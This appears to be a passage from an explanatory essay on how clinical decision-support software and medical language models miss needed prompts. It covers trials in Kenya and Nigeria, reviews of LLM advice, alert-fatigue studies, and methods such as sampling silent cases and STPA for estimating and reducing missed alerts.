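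The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences among clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

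The raw figures show more failures with the tool and the adjusted figure shows fewer, probably because the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and only 9% of those seen without it. If failures were common there for other reasons, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a small harm. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures.

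A panel of Kenyan family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The notes may have improved without a clear change in patients' health because the trial was too small to show the benefit, because most patients would have recovered anyway, or because the tool improved the notes more than the care.

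To check safety, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases.

This shows that the red alerts were mostly sound and that clinicians often neglected them. The review can't reveal missed prompts, because every case in it had an alert. The trial reports no similar review of green responses, so neither Penda study audits them directly. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, the model's responses with their colours, and the ratings for the 2,000 visits within a year of publication. Other researchers could then count the visits that the model marked green but the panel rated badly.

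Stories from the clinics have the same gap. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a child whom a clinician named Njeri referred to a specialist after a prompt from the tool. Without it, she said, the child "would have just gone home". If the tool had not prompted her, the child would presumably have gone home and no one would have known to report the case.

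### Fewer patients identified as at risk of diabetes

One result of the trial may be an effect of missing prompts. Clinicians with the tool classified 1,447 of 2,904 patients (50%) as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98). Perhaps clinicians asked less about diabetes when the tool did not prompt them to, especially with patients who had come about something else.

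The statistical evidence for the diabetes result is weak. It was one of nine comparisons covering prescribing, high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition, and Agweyu and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tests. If the tool had no effect on any of the nine, and they were independent, at least one would still look significant 37% of the time. With a p-value of 0.023, the diabetes result would not remain significant after the usual corrections.

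New diagnoses of high blood pressure were also slightly less common with the tool (4.7% against 5.5%), but diagnoses of malnutrition in children were slightly more common (38% against 36%). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, in which the model helped clinicians recognise patients who already had diabetes, and these patients moved from the "at risk" group to the group with a known diagnosis. The lower figure would then be an improvement, since people already known to have diabetes don't need to be screened for it.

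This is possible, but the published numbers give it little support. To explain the whole gap, clinicians with the tool would have had to recognise about 135 more patients with established diabetes than clinicians without it, or nearly one in 20 of the patients in the comparison. The paper reports 32 patients diagnosed with diabetes with the tool and 33 without it. Those figures may leave out people with an older diagnosis, so they do not refute the explanation, but a table of known diabetes in each group would settle the question.

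The practical effect was small in any case. Clinicians tested few of the patients they classified as at risk, 74 with the tool and 92 without it. If the tool did cause an omission, it led to perhaps 18 fewer tests among some 2,900 patients, and the difference in testing was not significant.

### Wrong plans that the model endorsed

An earlier version of AI Consult gives a better idea of how often the model overlooked a bad plan. In that version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback, which came as several paragraphs of text. From July to September 2024 they used it in 47% of consultations, so they got no prompt in the other 53%.

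In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of the consultations in which clinicians pressed the button. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8%) and rated the concern as major in 37. The researchers re-examined those 37 and found that most involved omissions. Typically, the clinician had already written down a wrong test or treatment, and the model's response supported it.

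When the software should prompt a clinician to reconsider, endorsing their decision is worse than showing nothing, because it gives them a reason not to reconsider.

In 420 of the reviewed consultations, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan from their first draft. The model had given helpful guidance in 362 of these, so at most 58, or about one in seven, lacked it. On these figures, clinicians ignored helpful advice far more often than the model failed to give it. But the reviewers worked from the notes, so they could not count problems that neither the clinician nor the model had picked up from the patient.

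Agweyu and colleagues were concerned that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of the gap may come from cases where the model endorsed a clinician's mistake. A clinician who has already chosen the wrong drug "follows" an endorsement by changing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means rewriting the plan. If so, the gap reflects clinicians' tendency to leave a plan alone more than a preference for bad advice.

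### Health workers in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas, who saw 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. As in the ISABEL studies, the workers recorded a plan, received feedback and could then revise the plan. Someone else also examined the same patients, which helps to show what a model misses.

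A physician at the clinic then examined and treated each patient independently, so the health workers' plans never affected anyone's care. Afterwards the physician rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Because of a mistake in the record system, this blinding worked properly only for the last 491 patients. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including tests that neither the health worker nor the physician had ordered.

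The health workers took the feedback seriously. They changed prescriptions in 54% of plans, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%, and said that it had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. The physicians saw much less improvement:

| Physician's judgement | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis was missing | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| A diagnosis was wrong or unnecessary | 18.6% | 18.8% |
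| A medicine was missing | 38.3% | 35.8% |
| Care instructions were missing | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| Any error | 64.2% | 63.3% |

Only the small decreases in missing medicines and missing instructions were statistically significant. The revised plans also contained more tests that the physicians considered useless, about 10 per 100 patients compared with 8.

The laboratory results show where the extra tests went. Converted from percentages into patients, they look like this:

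| Condition | Patients who had it | Not tested in first plan | Not tested in revised plan | Change in tests for patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 2 | 3 | 22 fewer |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 13 | 12 | 13 more |
| Anaemia | 49 | 45 | 44 | 23 more |

After the feedback, health workers ordered 23 more anaemia tests for patients who did not have anaemia and found one more patient who did. They had already missed most of the patients with anaemia, and the feedback did little to change that. The physicians' own first orders also missed about 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia, but the physicians ordered far fewer tests that came back negative.

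### Which errors drew no feedback

An error could survive because the model didn't mention it or because the health worker ignored the advice. Abaluck and colleagues don't report how many errors survived for each reason, but their figures give some indication for missing diagnoses. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. If the model had pointed out every missing diagnosis and health workers had added a third of them, the share of plans missing a diagnosis would have fallen from 43% to about 28%.

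It did not fall, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The model can therefore have raised only a small share of the missing diagnoses, unless health workers were especially reluctant to add one. Such reluctance seems unlikely, because they changed diagnoses in 41% of plans. The calculation is rough, since a plan that lacked two diagnoses would still count as incomplete after the health worker added one. Even so, it suggests that the main problem was prompts the model failed to give, whereas the Kenyan review suggested it was prompts that health workers ignored.

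This could be because the two studies used different standards. The Kenyan reviewers read the same notes as the model. The Nigerian physicians had examined the patients, so they could notice a disease that the notes gave no reason to suspect.

As with ISABEL, the health worker's own oversight could have caused the missed prompt. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving the model the symptoms the physician recorded. Its feedback improved, but closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Incomplete notes are therefore only part of the explanation, since the model still failed to raise important points when it had better notes.

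The health workers also did little to filter out the model's bad recommendations. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, and the health workers were only slightly better than chance at following the good ones. They reported an error by the model in 0.5% of consultations, although reporting one required them to fill in an explanation. In a questionnaire at the end, 56% agreed that the feedback sometimes contained errors.

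In a comparison of 59 selected patients, academic physicians who read the records found errors in 63% of the first plans and 48% of the revised ones, while the physicians who had treated the same patients found errors in 93% and 90%. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more care. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have known which patients would not keep up the treatment.

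This matters for the Kenyan results, because the physicians who rated Penda's visits also worked only from records. The improvement they found may be real, but some of it could reflect better note-taking. For the same reason, the error rates for green check marks are probably underestimates.

In the Nigerian study, the patients were sicker and more varied than those the health workers usually treat alone, and in 77% of cases the health worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician. The physicians, whose judgement served as the standard, also had test results that the health workers lacked. That raises the error rates for both versions of the plan but does not explain why the two were so similar.

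### Incomplete advice from medical language models

Other evaluations also find that language models leave out needed advice more often than they invent something false. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review of 31 studies, found clinically incomplete responses in 19 of them, more than any other safety problem. Ten studies reported unsafe recommendations, and ten reported fabrications or contradictions. These figures count studies, so they show how widespread the problem is but not how often it occurs in a given model's answers.

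In a smaller evaluation, *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a model's recommendations on breathing support for 20 patients. They found clinically important information missing in six cases and incorrect content in three, even though nearly all the recommendations agreed with the guidelines. The physicians agreed with only 65% of the recommendations.

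*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* tested models on 50 cancer scenarios. Reviewers rated the answers of OpenAI's o1-preview as completely comprehensive in 8% of scenarios, and found fabricated or unsupported content in only 3.3%. HopeAI, a more specialised system, gave completely comprehensive answers in 32.7%. Mostly comprehensive answers would be enough for many purposes, and including them raises the totals to 36% for o1-preview and 74% for HopeAI.

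These models and the original GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer ones would probably leave out less. Korom and colleagues note that better models came out soon after their study, but Penda had also valued GPT-4o's speed, because a slower, more thorough model might deliver its prompts too late.

The evaluations also asked models for advice, whereas AI Consult has to determine whether to flag anything at all. Its green check mark covers a whole field, so the clinician at least knows that the model flagged nothing there. When the model missed a problem in Nigeria, the health worker still received three or four recommendations about other matters and could easily assume that it had checked everything else. The developers who started from ChatGPT's code reviews were in a similar position.

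Longer answers would not necessarily solve this. Abaluck and colleagues instructed the model to keep its feedback short and discourage excessive testing, but 44% of the health workers still found the feedback too long and wordy. Penda loosened its threshold for the same reason. Both teams accepted that the model would omit some things so that clinicians would read the rest, but neither could specify in advance which diagnoses it would omit.

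## Finding missed prompts and designing for silence

Software for clinicians usually logs the prompts it displays and how users respond, but a missed prompt leaves no entry. A hospital can use its log to count the alerts its doctors overrode by going ahead anyway, but not the alerts they should have received and didn't. *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, a 2026 case study by Thomas, Kim and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that the only lasting record at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a simple list of the pop-ups that appeared. Details of how each rule ran disappear after 30 days.

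Counting how often a rule fires can reveal that it has stopped, but not how many errors a working rule misses. To estimate that number, someone has to examine decisions that the software did not flag.

### Checking a sample of silent cases

Suppose that clinicians make 10,000 decisions and the software flags 1,000 of them, 400 correctly. Reviewers then check 300 of the 9,000 silent cases, picked at random, and find six errors. If the same 2% rate holds for all the silent cases, the software missed about 180 errors:

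sensitivity = 400 / (400 + 180) ≈ 69%

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true error rate among the silent cases could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, or between 66 and 387 missed errors, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 51% to 86%. If reviewers checked 1,200 cases and found 24 errors, the interval would shrink to about 60% to 78%, but at ten minutes a case, the review would take 200 hours instead of 50. Even if a sample of 300 contained no errors, there could still be as many as about 90 missed errors among the silent cases.

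Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on risky cases. Suppose 1,000 of the silent cases involve patients who have kidney disease or take many medicines, and these contain 120 of the 180 errors. Reviewers who check 150 cases from this group and 150 from the other 8,000 will find about 19 errors instead of six, which gives the hospital more examples to learn from.

They then have to weight the results. With 18 errors in the risky group and one in the other, they would estimate 120 plus 53, or 173, missed errors. Treating the 300 cases as a plain random sample would give 570. The margin of error shrinks by only about a seventh, because most of the uncertainty comes from the large group, where reviewers may find one error or none.

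Even a small rate of reviewer error can distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly class 1% of sound decisions as errors, about three of the six errors aren't real, and the software missed about 90 rather than 180. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found excellent agreement between reviewers (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). But those reviewers were judging whether doctors had been right to override an alert that had already identified the problem. In a silent case, reviewers have to find the problem themselves, as the physicians who rated Penda's visits did, and those physicians often disagreed. Reviewers should also see flagged and silent cases mixed together without knowing which is which, because the software's silence may otherwise influence them.

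*Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts* describes a hospital that did this kind of check on alerts meant to catch patients who had two as-needed opioid orders for the same level of pain. The investigators first reviewed 20 alerts and found that all were correct, but this gave them no information about patients without an alert. They then reviewed the charts of 201 patients picked at random from 662 and found duplicate orders for 34. The alerts had a sensitivity of 94%, which implies that they missed two of the 34.

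With only 34 such patients, the true figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. The review was still useful, because six of the 34 had orders with vague instructions such as "any pain", and the hospital later added two alerts to cover such orders. The problem was unusually common, affecting 17% of the patients. If it had affected 1%, the 201 charts would have included about two such patients.

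### Planted cases and investigations after harm

A random sample is a poor way to find one broken rule. If the rule should fire once in 1,000 decisions, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 contains no case where it should have fired. It works better to use a seeded test case, such as a dangerous order entered for an invented patient, as in the Leapfrog test. If the hospital ran one automatically every night, it would find the broken rule within a day, however rarely real orders should trigger it.

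The test covers only problems that someone has thought of, and the invented patient has to resemble current patients in the relevant details. At Brigham and Women's, a test patient with the old amiodarone code would have triggered the thyroid reminder every night for three years, while patients with the new code did not trigger it. Test orders therefore need to go through the screens and drug lists that doctors use now. Some invented patients should also have incomplete records, because real patients often do.

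Writing the tests also takes time. The VA has about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. If each test took an hour, one person would need about two years to write one for every rule.

Investigators can also start from harm, such as a drug injury or a cancer that screening missed. They work back to the decision and ask whether the software should have prompted someone to reconsider it. This focuses effort on errors that mattered, and it can uncover dangers nobody had written a rule for.

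Investigating recorded injuries can't measure sensitivity, because many errors do no visible harm. If one missed error in 20 leads to a recorded injury, the 180 missed errors in the example would produce nine investigations. Harm that appears years later or at another hospital may not lead to any. Investigators who know how a case ended may also overestimate how obvious the warning signs were.

The inquiry also has to examine the software. Thomas and colleagues found that the VA team responsible for the software's rules had not received relevant findings from root cause analyses, which follow serious incidents. They recommend that these analyses examine whether a rule contributed to the harm or could prevent it from happening again.

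A hospital can look for missed alerts before a patient is harmed. *Impact of pharmacist-evaluated clinical decision support system alerts* looked back for patients who had left hospital with a stomach-acid medicine missing or wrongly prescribed, then checked which of them had triggered no alert.

### Asking in advance why an alert might not appear

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for predicting failures. Analysts first draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In a hospital, the software alerts the clinician, the health IT team changes the rules, and the vendor supplies new ones. For each of these control actions, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Then they work out what could cause each dangerous situation. The method therefore covers missing alerts even when no component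 has broken.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and other researchers applied it to the VA's software. In one of their scenarios, a clinician uses a single session to order two drugs that are dangerous together. The software has both orders and a rule against the combination, but it compares each new drug only with those already in the patient's chart, so no alert appears. In another scenario, the servers are overloaded, and the software skips some checks without notifying anyone. A seeded test could miss both problems if the first drug was already in the test patient's chart and the test ran at night, when the servers were not busy.

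According to the analysis, the VA's IT team usually learns that a rule is broken when a user submits a ticket. "If nobody submits a ticket, we just don't know that," one staff member told the researchers. About a third of the rules come from the vendor, Oracle, and the VA is several versions behind on some of them. Oracle's later updates often undo the IT team's repairs to these rules. Typically no one notices until a user complains, but users seldom complain about missing prompts, as the Brigham failures showed.

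STPA identifies ways an alert could fail to appear, but not how often each happens. The VA study did not test whether fixing the weaknesses reduces missed alerts. Some of its recommendations would clearly help, such as giving each rule an owner and automatically flagging rules when a drug's code changes, which would probably have caught the amiodarone failure. But several of its proposed measures count how often clinicians accept or ignore a rule's prompts, which can be recorded only when a prompt appears.

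### When another prompt is worth the interruption

The obvious remedy for missed prompts is to lower the threshold and show more of them. Whether a particular prompt is worthwhile depends on the chance that the decision is wrong (p), the expected gain from prompting if it is wrong (G), and the cost of the interruption (C). The user bears the cost whether or not the decision is wrong. On average, then, a prompt gains p × G and costs C, so it pays when

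p × G > C, or equivalently p > C / G

G is smaller than the harm the error would do, because a prompt achieves nothing if the user ignores it or would have caught the error anyway. Suppose preventing a serious dosing error is worth 200 interruptions. If a prompt would prevent the error half the time, G is 100, and the software should prompt whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. If users dismiss alerts so habitually that a prompt works only one time in ten, G is 20 and the threshold rises to 5%. For a minor error worth ten interruptions, the threshold would be 20% even if prompts worked half the time. Different kinds of error therefore need different thresholds.

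The share of alerts that are right is called the positive predictive value. Carli, Fahrni and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, reviewed published figures for it as a proxy for how relevant alerts are to clinicians. Because it averages over all alerts, it can mislead a hospital that is deciding whether to add more. In the sampling example, 40% of the alerts were right. If a lower threshold catches 60 of the 180 missed errors but adds 1,500 alerts, the average falls to 18%, but only 4% of the new alerts are right. The 4% is the figure to compare with C / G.

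Extra alerts may also change how people respond to the old ones. If clinicians corrected 80% of flagged errors before the change, the original 400 correct alerts led to 320 corrections. If the added interruptions reduce that rate to 70%, the 460 correct alerts lead to 322. The hospital would then interrupt clinicians 1,500 more times to correct two more errors.

### Evidence on alert fatigue

This loss of response is usually called alert fatigue, which *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes as poorly understood and inconsistently measured. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians might get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they might gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times.

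The researchers analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Their likelihood of accepting one also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Responses to six newly introduced reminders showed no pattern of decline over time. The results therefore favour overload as the explanation for lower acceptance, though the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

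The 30% figure implies that adding reminders can reduce the number a clinician acts on. A clinician who receives three reminders per visit, close to the median in the study, and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would fall to 14% and the total to 0.56. This assumes that the extra reminder causes the drop, which the study can't show because it compared clinicians who also differed in other ways. One result points in the opposite direction, since clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Removing repeats is still a sensible place to start. They made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts, and a hospital could cut many of them to make room for missing prompts.

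Override rates are high almost everywhere, ranging from 46% to 96% in the review of 23 studies. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, and that rates had stayed high for 20 years. The VA's software produced ten million alerts in 30 days, and users overrode 85.1% of them by one count and 92% by another.

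These last figures aren't necessarily the rate of nuisance alerts (those that are false or need no action), although Thomas and colleagues treat them that way. Some of the VA's alerts were purely informative, and clicking their only button, "OK", counted as an override. Clinicians also override alerts that are right. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that clinicians overrode 78% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and reviewers judged only 85 of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. By contrast, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that just 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen alerts that doctors often overrode.

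The measured acceptance rate for alerts also depends on how researchers count. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found that acceptance rates roughly doubled when researchers searched the patient's chart for a change to the prescription instead of counting clicks in the alert window. Counting clicks misses cases where a doctor closes the alert and lowers the dose a minute later.

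Thomas and colleagues also suggest that people often do worse with alerts than without them once more than about 10% to 30% of the alerts are nuisances, though they add that the limit depends on context. Germany's breast screening safety net is a counterexample, because it helped radiologists find cancers even though most of its alerts led to no diagnosis. The alerts were rare and the disease was serious, so C was low and G was high.

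### Sorting alerts by severity or by recipient

A hospital can reduce interruptions without switching alerts off by sorting them into tiers. The most dangerous orders might bring up a window that the doctor has to answer, while lesser problems produce a note at the side of the screen. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) reported that doctors complied more often with tiered alerts. Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 articles and found that tiering was one of the most common designs, but only tailoring alerts to people's roles, for example by sending some to a pharmacist, appeared to raise acceptance. Their review compared different hospitals with different rules, so it doesn't refute Paterno's finding, but it suggests that tiering doesn't always raise compliance.

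If an alert goes only to a pharmacist, the prescriber sees nothing, but someone still reviews the order. Hospitals have a reason not to route alerts this way, because alerts that only a pharmacist sees earn no credit in the Leapfrog test.

Some hospitals go further and turn off a whole severity tier of alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the number of alerts and the acceptance rate in the five months before and after such a change. Those two measures can't show how many errors went ahead because an alert no longer appeared. To find out, the hospital would have to review a sample of the orders that the old settings would have flagged.

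### Telling users what silence means

When it has no alert to show, the software could also briefly list what it checked, such as allergies and drug interactions, and what it could not, such as whether a dose is safe for the kidneys of a patient with no recent blood test. The clinician would then know what still needed checking. But the list can include only gaps that the software can detect. The faulty amiodarone rule ran exactly as written, so the software would have listed thyroid monitoring as checked.

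A simpler version distinguishes "no concern" from "not assessed". Penda's green check mark and Jabbour's "the model defers to you" are labels of this kind. But Penda's model often gave a green response to flawed plans, and the deferral message did not prevent missed treatments, so clear labels may be necessary but not sufficient. Users might also stop noticing "not assessed" if it appeared as often as the German software left examinations unclassified.

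None of the main experiments on missing prompts directly tested either proposal, and neither Jabbour nor Penda reported comparing a label with a blank screen. A direct test would pair the same errors with a blank screen, a "no concern" label and a "not assessed" label, and count how many errors people caught in each case.

Warning users that the software makes mistakes has had more testing. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI labelled each of the first 60 samples "positive" or "negative". It was wrong about ten of them, always the same kind. The researchers then switched the AI off for another 25 samples. The table gives the share of errors on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

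| Experiment | What participants received | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | AI, "20% of recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | AI, "80% of recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | AI, no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
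| | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| | No AI, general warning | 4% | 6% |

(In the third experiment, the group without AI worked alone throughout. The figures for the second are averages of two versions of the task.)

In the first experiment, the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no figure, and only in the second half of the AI phase. These limits matter because this experiment is often the most tempting to apply, since it only requires changing a sentence. In the second experiment, a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors by nearly half.

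The third experiment repeated the second and found almost no benefit from the warning while the AI was on. Warned or not, people with the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people without it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people once the AI was off, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never used it. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants, 15% against 24%, was not significant.

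The AI labelled every sample, so all three experiments tested wrong advice rather than missing advice. The closest thing to a missed prompt was a false negative, where the AI labelled a diseased sample "negative". In the second experiment, the warning reduced errors from 24% to 19% among people who saw false negatives, and from 35% to 15% among those who saw false positives. The difference between these reductions could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect warnings to work better against omissions. Skitka's training about omission errors didn't reduce them.

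A more specific warning might do better. A hospital that had sampled its silent cases could tell doctors that its software catches nearly all allergy conflicts but only a third of the drugs that are unsafe with a patient's diagnosis. Doctors would then know which checks to make themselves. None of these experiments tested such a warning, and the choice of figure would matter, since telling doctors that 2% of silent cases contain an error might only reassure them.

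### Duties to monitor missed prompts

Hospitals have little incentive to spend 50 hours reviewing decisions that no one has complained about. Regulation could create one, but Thomas and colleagues saw no sign that the US government required the vendor to do an effective hazard analysis, which they describe as standard practice in every safety-critical industry. Their comment is about anticipating failures and doesn't address what the law requires once a system is in use. Decision support that isn't regulated as a medical device is also exempt from any monitoring those regulations require.

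In Europe, the Artificial Intelligence Act requires human oversight of AI in high-impact areas, but Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define what adequate supervision would involve. Oversight by the user does little about missed prompts, because the clinician responsible for noticing the failure is the same one who received no prompt.

Whether a monitoring duty helped would depend on its details. A duty to report incidents applies only once someone has linked an injury to the software. A duty to track override rates would miss cases where the software gave no prompt, and it could distort the decisions it measures. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, warns that if departing from a recommendation requires extra documentation, following it may seem safer than using one's own judgement.

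A duty that covers missed prompts would have to require an estimate of sensitivity from a sample that includes cases with no prompt, repeated after major updates. The opioid study needed 201 charts to estimate sensitivity for one small group of alerts. At that rate, checking each of the VA's 4,000 rules separately would take about 800,000 chart reviews. Reviewers could check many rules in the same chart, but a realistic duty would still have to start with the rules whose failure could do the most harm.
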